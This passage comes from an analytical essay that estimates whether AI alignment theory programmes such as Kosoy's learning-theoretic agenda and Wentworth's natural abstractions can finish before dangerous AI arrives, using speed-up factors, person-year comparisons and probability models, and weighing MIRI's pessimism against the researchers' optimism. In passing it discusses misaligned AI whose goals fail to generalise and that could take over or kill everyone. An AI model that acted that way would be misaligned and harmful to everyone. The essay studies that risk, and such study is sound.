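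The shares matter most in the formula, and they differ between programmes. Wentworth's search for the next foothold mostly consists of finding the right questions and definitions. If proving and checking take only 20% of his time, the same AI makes his programme 1.2 times faster. On his 2024 estimate, he would now need to go 3.5 to 4.75 times as fast. For the AI to provide that speedup, proving and checking would have to make up 73% to 81% of the work. The LTA, with its long list of precise problems, should have a higher share of proving and checking than Wentworth's programme. But nobody has published a record of how researchers in either programme spend their time, and such a record would greatly improve the estimate.

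To apply the speed-up factor, an estimator should measure the pace of work up to the end of 2025, estimate how many years of work remain at that pace, and divide by the factor. With a factor of 2.4, 30 years of work would take 12.5 years. Results from 2026 may already include AI help, so including them in the earlier pace would count some of that help twice. The estimator should also repeat the calculation every few months, because a factor based on AI's abilities in August would have been out of date by November.

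### How much people need to understand

The calculation assumes that a proof is finished once a computer has checked it, but a proof can be correct without anyone understanding it. Alpöge doesn't yet understand every argument in his own proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, noted that nobody does and found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. The five physicists who assessed the Yang–Mills result confirmed that the computer-checked theorem was the right one, but they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version.

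Wentworth thinks human understanding remains the bottleneck even when AI does much of the research, because people have to know what to ask for and recognise whether they got it. This is plausible for his programme, which aims for people to understand an AI's concepts well enough to choose a good target among them, and a very long Lean proof that nobody can follow wouldn't help with that choice.

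The opposite view is that programmes with well-posed mathematical problems now stand to gain more from AI than any other part of alignment research, because AI is strongest where a computer can check the answer. Kosoy's case for the LTA fits this view well. Someone who relies on a proof that an AI design is safe needs to understand what the theorem claims and check that its assumptions hold, but doesn't need to follow each step of the proof, and Lean makes it much safer to skip those steps.

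This argument works best near the end of a programme, once people know which theorem they want. Before that, theorists often learn from the details of a proof that a definition is too weak or an assumption unnecessary, and then change the question. If AI does the proving, somebody still has to extract those lessons. If that takes 10% of the programme's original time, the programme in the example above takes 51.2% of its original time instead of 41.2%, and the speed-up falls from 2.4 to just under 2. AI could help here by turning long proofs into short explanations, but researchers have only begun to do this for the Riemann proof.

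### A faster programme and a nearer deadline

AI that helps theorists also helps the people who make AI more capable. Suppose dangerous AI is six years away at the current pace, and AI makes capability research three times faster. The six years shrink to two, in which theorists working 2.4 times as fast do 4.8 years' worth of work. That is less than the six years' worth they would have done if AI had sped up neither field.

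AI helps theory gain on capability research only if it speeds up theory more. If AI made capability research three times faster, it would have to speed up 68% of theoretical work 50-fold for theory to keep pace. If it could speed up only 60%, theory would fall behind even if proving and checking took no time, because the remaining 40% would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of 2.5.

It also matters which kind of research AI speeds up first. Suppose AI speeds up mathematics now but capability research only after two years. The remaining four years of capability work then take 16 months, so the deadline is three years and four months away, and theorists can do about eight years' worth of work before it. Theory could speed up first because theorists need little computing power, while capability researchers have to wait for large experiments. But AI does best on work with clear scores, which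 capability research usually has.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and their tasks are smaller and easier to score than most work at leading AI companies. If superintelligence is the deadline, the change cuts the time left after December 2026 from 3.6 years to 2.0. Theorists working 2.4 times as fast could do 8.7 years' worth of work by mid-2030 but only 4.9 by late 2028. Forecasts like these already assume that AI will speed up AI research, so an estimator who uses one as the deadline shouldn't move it earlier to account for that speedup.

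Slowing only capability research would change the result far more than better provers would. If the deadline in the first example stayed six years away while theorists kept their AI help, they could do about 14.6 years' worth of work before it, three times as much as in the race.

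## Calculating the chance of finishing in time

Extra staff, AI help and policy affect how fast a programme moves or how long it has. To calculate the chance of finishing in time, an estimator also needs to know how much work remains. The amount of work other hard problems took gives a rough idea of this.

### How much work other problems took

Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, running from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley (2026) added rough estimates in person-years to the scale and compared them with the amount of work people have done on AI safety.

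| Problem | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Thermodynamics, a part of steam-engine safety | 1820–1880 | 500–1,200 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, unfinished | Since 1971 | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety, unfinished | Since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 |

Dearnaley guesses that AI safety is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding detailed routine work that AI might soon do. With the figures in the table, these guesses imply a total of 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. That fits Dearnaley's conclusion that alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety but easier than Apollo.

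AI models produced every figure in the table. Claude estimated the work on steam engines, rocketry and P versus NP. For AI safety, Dearnaley asked Claude and ChatGPT for several estimates, most of which started from a headcount of safety organisations, and kept the lowest and highest numbers. Their estimates differed widely, with one of Claude's at 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and one of ChatGPT's at 12,000 to 26,000. The share of the work already done is Dearnaley's gut feeling, and the answer depends on it just as much, because changing it from 20% to 10% doubles the total.

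The headcount comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which counted about 600 full-time technical staff and found that their number had grown by 21% a year. The true growth rate may be higher, because McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, which overstates staff numbers in the early years.

If a field has always grown by 20% a year, the total work it has done also grows by 20% a year. After five years the total is

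1.2⁵ = 2.5

times as large, so a field that is 10% to 20% done today would be 25% to 50% done. At that rate it would need another 9 to 13 years to finish. Dearnaley wants the field to grow by 50% a year instead, which seems possible because applications to training programmes have been rising about that fast. In five years the field would then have 7.6 times its present staff. But it would have done only four times its present total of work, since most of the newcomers would arrive late in the period, and it would be 40% to 80% done.

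These figures don't apply to a programme of two people. CORAL and Timaeus together make up less than 2% of the staff that McAleese counted, and CORAL has not grown with the field. If two people have worked on the LTA since 2018 and have done 10% of what it needs, they have put in 16 of the 160 person-years required. Five more years would take them to 16%, not 25%, and they would need 72 years from now to finish.

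The field's total person-years could also be the wrong thing to count. If aligning a superintelligence depends on one abstract advance that few people are working on, most of the 3,600 to 27,000 person-years contributed little to it. Dearnaley gives infra-Bayesianism and agent foundations as examples of possible sources for such an advance, but doubts that alignment depends on a single advance, because safety in most fields comes from many layers of precautions.

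Thermodynamics is a closer comparison for a theory programme than steam-engine safety as a whole, because boiler inspectors did two thirds of the safety work. A team of 40 would need 12 to 30 years to match the work that went into thermodynamics, and a team of two would need 250 to 600 years. But this is a single example, and people chose it because the theory succeeded.

### How long conjectures stay open

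Mathematics has a larger set of examples. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, looked at when people proposed and settled the conjectures that Wikipedia mentions. The share still open falls by half about every 117 years. At that rate, the chance that someone settles a given conjecture within five years is

1 − 2^(−5/117) = 3%.

*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) studied 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60. A constant rate of 1% a year fitted the data reasonably well, which gives an open conjecture a 5% chance of being settled within five years.

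Both figures are probably too low for an ordinary research problem. Conjectures proved within a few years rarely become famous, so lists of famous conjectures overrepresent hard ones. There are also far more mathematicians now than when many of these problems were new. Hisano and Sornette concluded that their data were too sparse and the conditions too changeable for a meaningful answer, but their best guess was a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. Nobody did, which is only weak evidence against their method because it had implied a 59% chance of that outcome.

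A bigger problem today is that the data describe people working without AI. For its October release, OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved about 230 of them and settled special cases of another 100. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. At 1% a year, mathematicians would have solved about 40 of the 4,000 in a year. The comparison is loose because the two sets of problems differ, but the old rate is clearly no guide to future progress. Professional forecasters were surprised too. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, then appeared.

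A newer, faster rate for conjectures would still apply only to precisely stated questions. It might help predict how long one of the LTA's regret bounds will stay open, but not how long Wentworth and Lorell will need to work out their next question.

### When the difficulty is unknown

An estimator may not even know whether a programme needs hundreds or tens of thousands of person-years. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model for such cases in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). It assumes that the problem yields once people have put in a certain total amount of work, and not before. The total could be anything between a lower limit x and an upper limit y, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. The chance of success by the time people have put in z person-years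 is then

P(success by z) = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x).

Suppose a programme has spent 50 person-years without finishing, and the total it needs could be anywhere from 50 to 50,000. Going from 50 to 50,000 means multiplying by 1,000, which takes almost exactly ten doublings. Each doubling has the same chance of containing the answer, so the first one, from 50 to 100, has a chance of

ln 2 ÷ ln 1,000 = 0.693 ÷ 6.908 = 10%.

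The upper limit is a guess, but the result doesn't depend on it much. With a limit of 5,000 person-years the chance is 15%, and with 500,000 it is 7.5%. If the programme hasn't finished after 100 person-years, the next doubling has a slightly higher chance, 11%, but requires twice as much work as the previous one.

In this model, extra staff help less and less. If people can share the work, the chance of success within five years would be

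| Staff | Person-years added | Chance of success within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3% |
| 20 | 100 | 16% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 44% |

In this model, the time a field needs to double its total work also depends on how fast the field grows. A field that has always grown by 20% a year doubles its total work every 3.8 years. A programme with a constant number of staff takes as long to double its total work as it has already existed, so an eight-year-old programme needs eight more years.

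Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and gives every doubling the same chance of success however many have already failed. The estimator then has to choose that chance directly, which most people will find harder than guessing an upper limit.

The model works badly when people know more than it assumes. Researchers in the LTA know that they still have to solve several subproblems and merge the results, so they can be almost certain that they won't finish next month. Suppose they know that the total is at least 200 person-years. Then they have no chance of finishing between 50 and 100 person-years, and the chance of finishing by 400 is only 13%. They may also know an upper limit. If there is a slow but reliable method that takes 1,000 person-years, the total is at most 1,000.

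The model also applies only if the problem has a solution. If the estimator thinks there is an 80% chance that it does, the 10% becomes 8%. Failing to find a solution should lower the 80%, but only slowly: one more unsuccessful doubling reduces it to 78%, because a hard but solvable problem would very probably still be unsolved after that much work.

### Combining the work with the deadline

An estimator can usually narrow the range further than this. Wentworth's 2024 figures, for instance, imply 30 to 40 years of remaining work. Let W be the median number of years the work will take at the current pace, D the median number of years until the deadline, and s the speed-up factor. The programme finishes in time if the years of work required at the current pace, divided by s, are fewer than the years until the deadline.

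A lognormal distribution is convenient for both quantities. It means that the logarithm of the number of years follows a bell curve, so that taking twice as long as the median is as likely as taking half as long. The width of the bell curve is the log standard deviation, σ. If the two quantities are independent, the difference between their logarithms also follows a bell curve, and the squares of the widths add up. The chance of finishing in time is then

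P = Φ( ln(s × D ÷ W) ÷ √(σ_W² + σ_D²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The following inputs are only illustrative, and the results are not a forecast for any real programme. Take a median of 35 years' work with σ_W = 1.0, which gives an 80% chance that the work takes between about 10 and 126 years. Take a median deadline of 5 years with σ_D = 0.8, which gives an 80% chance that it falls between about 2 and 14 years from now. With no speed-up,

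P = Φ( ln(5 ÷ 35) ÷ √1.64 ) = Φ(−1.95 ÷ 1.28) = Φ(−1.52) = 6%.

Even though the median work is seven times too long, there is a 6% chance of finishing in time, because the work could turn out to be unusually easy, the deadline unusually late, or both.

| | Deadline in 5 years | Deadline in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Current pace | 6% | 16% |
| Four times the current pace | 33% | 54% |

Five more years add 10 percentage points to the chance of finishing in time at the current pace of research, and 21 at four times that pace. Delay and faster research therefore increase each other's benefit, so people who want a pause and people who want to fund theory have more reason to support both.

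In Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, 212 forecasters gave a median chance of 1% that people will solve the problem of controlling AI before the first "weak" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Weak AGI is an easier milestone than an AI able to cause a catastrophe, so this deadline is earlier.

### Which input matters most

The formula uses W, D and s only in the ratio s × D ÷ W. Doubling the speed, doubling the time to the deadline or halving the work would each raise the chance of finishing in time from 6% to 16%. The input that an estimator knows least about is therefore the most important. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time from the 6% case.

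| Input | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median work at the current pace | 100 years | 10 years | 1% to 29% |
| Speed-up factor | 1 | 4 | 6% to 33% |
| Median deadline | 2.5 years | 10 years | 2% to 16% |
| σ of the work | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2% to 13% |
| σ of the deadline | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4% to 12% |

The remaining work is the input that matters most, even though the speed-up has almost as large an effect in the table. The range from 10 to 100 years is narrow for a theory that nobody has finished. If the median could be anywhere from 3.5 to 350 years, the chance could be anywhere from 61% to less than 0.1%. An estimator with a week to improve the calculation should therefore spend most of it on the list of unsolved problems, not on forecasts of when AI will become dangerous.

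The deadline is better documented, although the σ of 0.8 is probably too small. Ord (2026) argues in *Broad timelines* that everyone should have a wide distribution over when AI will transform the world. Ord points out that Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work, but an 80% range from 1 to more than 25 years away. Ord's own forecast is unusually relevant because it is for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned. It has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

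An estimator can convert a published range into σ. In a lognormal distribution, the 80% range covers 2.56 standard deviations on the log scale, so Ord's range gives

σ_D = ln(100 ÷ 3) ÷ 2.56 = 1.4.

Kokotajlo's forecast gives about 1.3. With the other inputs unchanged, a programme with 35 years of work left has a 26% chance of finishing in time on Ord's forecast and 9% on Kokotajlo's. The lognormal curve fits Ord's forecast only roughly. It gives a 26% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, while Ord puts this at about 20%.

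Hisano and Sornette offer some support for a σ of about 1 for the work. They fitted both a constant rate and a lognormal distribution to the conjectures, and the lognormal, with a σ of 1.2, described the data about as well as the constant rate. Using 1.2 instead of 1.0 raises the chance of finishing in time from 6% to 9%. The log-uniform range from 50 to 50,000 person-years is much wider, with a σ of about 2.0, which would give 18%.

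So the less an estimator knows about a programme that is far behind, the higher its estimated chance of finishing in time. This is mathematically correct, because someone who knows very little can't rule out that the problem is easy, but it shouldn't reassure anyone. A researcher who has worked on the problem for eight years can usually rule out the easiest cases, and an estimator should remove those from the distribution before calculating the chance.

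### Corrections to the formula

The formula assumes that the work and the deadline are independent. They aren't, because the same AI could speed up both theory and the development of dangerous systems. If theory goes quickly mainly in the worlds where the deadline is also early, the lucky cases that make up the 6% become rarer. With a correlation of ρ between the two logarithms, the denominator becomes

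√(σ_W² + σ_D² − 2ρσ_Wσ_D).

A ρ of 0.5 lowers the 6% to 2%. It raises the 54% slightly, to 56%, because less uncertainty helps a programme that is ahead at the median. The correlation could also be negative. For example, governments that agree to slow AI down might also fund theory, so the work would finish sooner when the deadline is later. A ρ of −0.5 would raise the 6% to 11%.

Correlation only describes how the two quantities vary together around their medians, but AI help can also move the medians. If theory becomes four times faster but the same AI halves the time to the deadline, the chance is 16%, not 33%.

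The estimate also needs a correction for serial time, as in Soares's toy model. Suppose the longest chain of dependent steps in this programme takes at least five years, and neither extra staff nor AI can shorten it. This hardly changes the 6% chance at the current pace, because the work would rarely have taken less than five years anyway. But it lowers the chance with a fourfold speed-up from 33% to 26%. A ten-year minimum lowers that chance to 14%, and no speed-up could then raise it above 19%, the chance that the deadline is more than ten years away. The correction therefore matters most for programmes that expect a large speed-up.

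A programme could also finish its theory and find that it doesn't help with the AI systems that companies build, as Matolcsi fears will happen with the LTA. The estimator should multiply the result by the chance that the target is right and by the chance that the problem can be solved at all.

| Correction | Current pace, deadline in 5 years | Four times the pace, deadline in 5 years | Four times the pace, deadline in 10 years |
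|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 33% | 54% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 2% | 27% | 56% |
| Serial minimum of 5 years | 6% | 26% | 51% |
| 50% chance that the target is right | 3% | 17% | 27% |

Slow progress is sometimes a reason to revise both the probability that the target is right and the estimate of the remaining work. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* studies a problem-solver who can't tell whether an attempt failed because the idea was bad or because the problem is hard. The solver's best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones.

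Here is how a missed milestone could affect the calculation. Suppose an estimator thinks there is a 50% chance that a programme has the right target. If it does, it has a 40% chance of passing some demanding test within three years, and if it doesn't, it has no chance. After three years without a pass, the chance that the target is right falls to

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%.

The 17% in the table then becomes 12%, before any change to the estimate of the remaining work. A milestone that the programme could reach even with the wrong target, such as raising money, would give no reason to change the 50%.

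### Counting partial results

So far the calculation counts only a finished programme as a success. One way to include partial results is to calculate a separate chance of reaching each finish line in time. In the earlier example, the programme needs 2 years for useful concepts, 8 for a partial tool and 25 for a proven protocol. If these figures are medians at the current pace, the median deadline is 5 years and σ is the same as before, the chances are 76%, 36% and 10%.

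Unfinished work may also have some value. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a programme with no hope of finishing for decades can be worth continuing, because people could hand it to AIs once there are AIs capable of doing research. The better people understand a line of research by then, the better they can direct the AIs and the less they have to rely on the AIs' judgement.

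Several readers of Nesov's essay disagreed about how much this is worth. One thought that AI would take up a theory only if the leaders of AI companies respected it, since they control most of the computing power. Another replied that independent researchers can use nearly the same models and don't need anyone's permission.

A more sceptical reader guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. To see what that would mean, let v be the value of the unfinished work as a share of the value of the finished theory. The expected value of the programme, as a share of what it would be worth if it were certain to finish in time, is

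P + (1 − P) × v.

With v = 10%, the expected value is 16% when P is 6%, so most of the reason to fund such a programme would be the partial results it would produce even if it didn't finish in time. When P is 54%, the expected value is 59%, and partial results add little to it.

The right v differs between programmes. Kosoy's doubts about an incomplete theory suggest a lower v for the LTA than for natural abstractions. v could even be negative, since the sceptical reader also worried that a flawed theory might lead AI researchers in the wrong direction. If v were −5%, the expected value in the 6% case would fall to about 2%.

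## Why MIRI and the programmes' researchers read the record differently

MIRI's leaders and Kosoy have seen the same theorems and setbacks. MIRI concluded that theory almost certainly won't be ready in time and moved most of its effort to policy, while Kosoy went on proving theorems. They expect dangerous AI at different dates, but this explains only part of their disagreement.

### MIRI's case

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged that alignment research, including its own, had made little progress "relative to what's required". It thought most of the field was either working on questions with little bearing on the core difficulties or making assumptions that removed them. The deadline also mattered, and in an autumn 2023 poll MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI. MIRI had long thought a technical solution more likely than an effective international agreement. It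 changed its mind partly because it had lost hope in a technical solution, and partly because politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than it had expected.

By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) was describing alignment research, including its own, as moving "far too slow[ly]" to prevent disaster. In its next fundraiser, MIRI (2025) listed alignment papers among what past donations had paid for.

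Soares had explained the complaint about core difficulties in 2022, in a review of about fifteen approaches. He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point work far outside the situations it was trained on, and that its good behaviour won't carry over the same way. He calls this the sharp left turn. Evolution, for example, selected humans for having children, but humans became clever enough to invent birth control. Soares thinks researchers have basically no idea how to make an AI keep any chosen aim through such a change, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible. He therefore asked whether each approach, if it succeeded, would help with this problem.

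| Soares's judgement in 2022 | Approaches | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tackles part of the central problem | About 3 | Research that MIRI supports, such as Kosoy's |
| Might help if it does far better than he expects | 1 or 2 | Natural abstractions, very ambitious interpretability |
| Might make AI slightly safer | About 2 | Current interpretability |
| Assumes the problem away or tries to avoid it | 9 or more | Training AI to be truthful, agreements between developers |

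Soares was glad that Wentworth was working on the real problem. If Wentworth's natural abstractions programme succeeded, people could still find an AI's concept of diamond after its way of thinking had changed. But Soares thinks the programme probably rests on a wrong guess. Even if the structure of the world determines which concepts are useful, he doubts that understanding this would let people read the concepts of an alien mind.

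Soares credited Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant with identifying parts of cognition that nobody understands well. But he expected that, at the last decade's rate of progress, it would take a century of research like theirs before anyone understood minds well enough to align them. Three to six people were doing this research, so a century of it is 300 to 600 person-years. Fifty people could finish that in 6 to 12 years if they could divide the work perfectly. Soares didn't expect researchers to combine their efforts that well, but he thought one of the fifty might find an idea that resolved everything else.

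Soares's pessimism in 2022 was about neglect. In a passage that a commenter quoted under MIRI's update, he calls alignment "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field" and complains that nobody seems to be working on the hard parts. He said the odds might be favourable if two hundred people were working on a hundred fairly independent programmes as good as Wentworth's. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. He no longer believes that 30 to 50 years of hard work would be enough unless people first enhanced human intelligence, because he thinks today's institutions can't tell real alignment research from bogus research.

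*How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that people probably wouldn't have much trouble if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. Without retries, even three hundred years would very likely end with everyone agreeing on a wrong theory. Scholars agreed that the Sun went round the Earth until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. In alignment, the observation that refutes a popular theory might be a superintelligence killing everyone.

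### The case for carrying on

Kosoy judges progress relative to the hours people have worked, and has found no obstacle that would make the LTA unworkable. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Petillo that a mathematical theory is the key in practically any world. If policy delays dangerous AI, Kosoy said, "it's only buying us time", and people still need something to do with that time.

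Supporters of theory also point out that few people have worked on it. One of them noted that CERN costs about €1.2 billion a year, probably more than the world has spent on technical and policy work on AI risk in twenty years. If the effort has been that small, the lack of a finished theory is weak evidence that the problem is hard. Unless progress can come suddenly, though, it is much better evidence that the theory isn't close.

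### Whether progress comes suddenly

The commenter on MIRI's update who thought ten years might be enough argued that original thinkers seem to most people to be doing something odd in a corner until they publish work that makes everything clear. The commenter's examples were Einstein's 1905 papers, Newton's "year of wonders" and Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had many of the ideas of special relativity, but they never gave up the old notions of space and time. So a field may be one change of concepts away from success without looking close to it.

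All of these examples are successes, so they show only that sudden progress is possible, not how often it happens. Einstein also spent about thirty years looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism and never found one. Astronomers placed the Earth at the centre of the universe for more than a thousand years, and nobody has settled P versus NP, which was posed in 1971. To estimate how often sudden progress happens, someone would have to list problems that once looked as confusing as alignment does and count how many were solved within ten years.

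Even the successful theories took time. Darwin had the idea of natural selection by 1838 and published the *Origin* in 1859. Newton's year of wonders began in 1665, but his full theory of gravity didn't appear until 1687. A theory that surprises outsiders may have taken its author twenty years. If alignment theory arrives suddenly in the next five years, somebody has probably been working on it for a while.

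The argument also depends on how many breakthroughs the theory needs. Suppose they come at random, on average one every ten years. The chance of at least one in the next five years is

1 − e^(−0.5) = 39%,

but the chance of at least three is only 1.4%. The LTA, with its seven subproblems and the task of merging the solutions, probably needs several. AI could raise the rate, as it has for well-posed mathematical problems this year, but the commenter was talking about finding new concepts, and there is less evidence that AI can do that.

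### Distance covered and distance left

Estimates based on the LTA's list of subproblems support both readings, depending on whether one looks at what the programme has achieved or at what remains. In one set of estimates, it went from 4.9 points out of 100 in April 2023 to 8.5 in December 2026. A handful of people thus raised the score by 73%, but they reduced the remaining points by only about 4%, from 95.1 to 91.5. At that pace the rest would take another 93 years. This is close to Soares's century, but the points are guesses, and the less favourable set of estimates would give 210 years.

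Two people in one online discussion disagreed in the same way about the whole field. One didn't think the last ten years of work clearly amounted to 10% of what was needed, and guessed there was a 25% chance of solving the problem given another hundred years and a free hand to build the field. The other listed several advances, including natural latents and discoveries about the algorithms inside neural networks, and would have felt very good about the pace if there were no deadline, but was also pessimistic because of "the sheer lack of time".

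MIRI uses the right measure for judging whether a programme will finish in time. Progress per hour is more useful for deciding whether to hire, since a programme that achieves a lot with two people may be worth expanding to ten.

### Which problems count as central

Kosoy and Soares agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Kosoy told Petillo that enough trial and error will eventually produce very capable agents, but that nothing similar pulls them towards human values. Kosoy also said that Soares had stated this point most clearly. Kosoy concludes that people need a general theory of agents before they build such systems, and Soares agrees that such a theory would help.

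MIRI and the programmes' researchers have different ideas about what to build with alignment theory. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* describes MIRI's intended AI as superhuman in a few areas, such as designing tiny machines, and confined to them, on the assumption that a restricted system is easier to align. Kosoy thinks a full superintelligence that has learned its user's values would be easier. A theorem about learning values is therefore a direct step towards Kosoy's goal, but it might be of little help to someone trying to keep an AI within limits.

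People also disagree about what still counts as an open problem once a proof exists. A commenter on Soares's review had designed an agent that, with one setting high enough, provably wouldn't try to kill everyone and would eventually at least match human intelligence. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment. In addition, no real computer could run the agent, and training might take enormously long. The commenter called these three limitations "computer science problems, not philosophy problems" and was baffled that so few people discussed the result. Kosoy lists the first two among the main obstacles. An estimator who treats them as details to sort out later would consider the field far more advanced than Kosoy does.

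Soares's remarks on interpretability also apply to much of what Timaeus does. He supports such tools, but he thinks they could solve the central problem only if they kept working on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn. Even very accurate measurements of how today's networks learn to match brackets wouldn't change his mind much.

### MIRI's own record as evidence

MIRI worked on agent foundations for about ten years without getting the theory it wanted. Wentworth discounts this record because he thinks MIRI was asking slightly different questions from his. A member of MIRI's team replied that MIRI's goal and Wentworth's were fairly similar. He suggested that Wentworth should lower his hopes at least as much as he would if MIRI had spent about five years on exactly Wentworth's goal.

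As the MIRI researcher said, this isn't a large change, because the team had averaged only about four people. Over five years, that is about 20 person-years. Cotton-Barratt's model treats each doubling between 10 and 10,000 person-years as equally likely, so 20 person-years would rule out only one doubling in ten.

MIRI's failure is also evidence about its forecasts. Wei Dai, who has debated strategy with MIRI since 2011, thought then that it was overconfident about solving alignment quickly. In the discussion of MIRI's update, Dai wrote that it was probably overconfident again, this time about how hard the problem is. MIRI could answer that it has learned from the failure, which would justify giving up its early optimism but not near-certainty that others will fail too.

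### Whether theory can be corrected without experiments

If the book site is right that theories go wrong until observations correct them, the programmes need some way to find their mistakes before anyone builds a superintelligence. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025), who researches the subject, finds it hard even to imagine a relevant experiment. Powerful agents don't exist yet, so nobody can test them. Altair thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and now have to make sense of it, much as the founders of computer science worked out what computers could do.

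One critic replied that a theory of agents should apply to humans and to current AI models, and that testing it on the models takes few resources. The critic added that for every mathematical model that describes the world well, there are a great many equally elegant ones that don't, and people remember only the ones that turned out to be useful. Another commenter answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that reasoning from first principles produced Turing machines, information theory and much of Galileo's physics. The critic responded that such theories succeeded because scientists then tested and corrected them.

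The critic is right about the testing, which can take a long time. In 1961, Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and physicists first confirmed it experimentally in 2012. But the examples also show that a theory can be correct long before anyone tests it, which the book site's argument makes sound very unlikely.

Asked what would convince people that an AI is aligned, Kosoy described a detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions people had checked with computational experiments and evidence from other sciences. These checks would catch many errors, but they would miss an assumption that holds for every system people can test and fails for a superintelligence. MIRI's objection therefore still applies, though less strongly. The checks would make a wrong consensus less likely, but nobody knows by how much.

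SLT is in the best position here, because its researchers can test their predictions on networks they train themselves. Wentworth and Lorell have tried tests on image generators, though they learned little from the results. The LTA has done the least work with real systems so far, only small experiments such as the infra-Bayesian prototype.

### How closely the critics have studied the work

Soares warned readers that his review would be especially cursory about Kosoy and Garrabrant. He also apologised for not showing most of the researchers his summaries of their plans, because waiting for their replies was delaying publication. His estimate of a century extrapolates from the period between roughly 2012 and 2022, but the LTA dates only from 2018 and infra-Bayesianism from 2020. Natural latents and decision-estimation theory came after the review. The review is therefore good evidence of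 what MIRI thought in 2022, but a poor guide to the programmes as they are now.

A critic can see without following every proof that much of the work remains, as Kosoy also says. Judging whether a programme's main idea is wrong takes more study. Soares gave his conclusion on natural abstractions in the review but left most of his reasons for later. The people who know a programme's details best chose to work on it, which makes their estimates too optimistic on average. They also have no more experience than Soares of what it takes to finish such a theory. He worked on the problem for a few years and failed, though he attributed this partly to not being very good at it.

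### Why the same evidence leaves them apart

Suppose the two sides settled all of this and agreed on what the record shows. They could still reach very different conclusions. Bayes' rule says that

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the programme will succeed in time than if it won't. Suppose that steady theorems without applications have a ratio of 1.5. An optimist who starts at 30% has odds of 30 to 70, which become 45 to 70, or 39%. A pessimist who starts at 3% has odds of 3 to 97, which become 4.5 to 97, or 4.4%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and the gap between them has grown from 27 percentage points to almost 35.

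The ratio is low because a programme that will succeed too late also produces theorems. Suppose the chance of a steady run of theorems is 90% for a programme that will succeed in time, 80% for one that will succeed too late and 50% for one that never will. If a third of the programmes that miss the deadline eventually succeed, the average chance for those that miss it is 60%, and the ratio is 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5. Someone who thinks lack of time is the main problem, as MIRI does, will expect more of the failures to be late successes. If all the failures are, the ratio is only about 1.1, and the pessimist's 3% rises to 3.4%. So it is reasonable for MIRI to change its mind very little when Kosoy publishes another theorem.

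Reasonable people can have starting points this far apart. With the same spreads as before, the formula for the chance of finishing in time gives 3% for Soares's century of work and a deadline nine years away, the median in MIRI's poll. It gives 29% for fifty years of work and a deadline 25 years away. Kosoy hasn't published such figures, but 25 years fits the "multiple decades" that Kosoy expects. Changing only the deadline to 25 years would raise the 3% to 14%, and changing only the amount of work to fifty years would raise it to 9%.

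Only evidence that a failing programme rarely produces could bring MIRI and the researchers closer together. For the LTA, that could be an efficient agent with a proven regret bound in a world with traps. For natural abstractions, it could be a method that finds the same human concept in several very different models and still finds it after further training. Timaeus's former staff could publish a prediction of how a change in training data will affect a frontier model in situations it wasn't trained on, and turn out to be right.

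Suppose such a result has a 40% chance of appearing within three years if the programme will succeed in time, and a 4% chance if it won't, giving a likelihood ratio of 10. If the result appeared, the optimist's estimate that the programme will succeed in time would rise from 30% to 81%, and the pessimist's from 3% to 24%. If the three years passed without it, their estimates would fall to 21% and 1.9%. Both would need to agree on these chances in advance, because otherwise the pessimist could decide afterwards that the result had nothing to do with the central problem.

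### People who fit neither side

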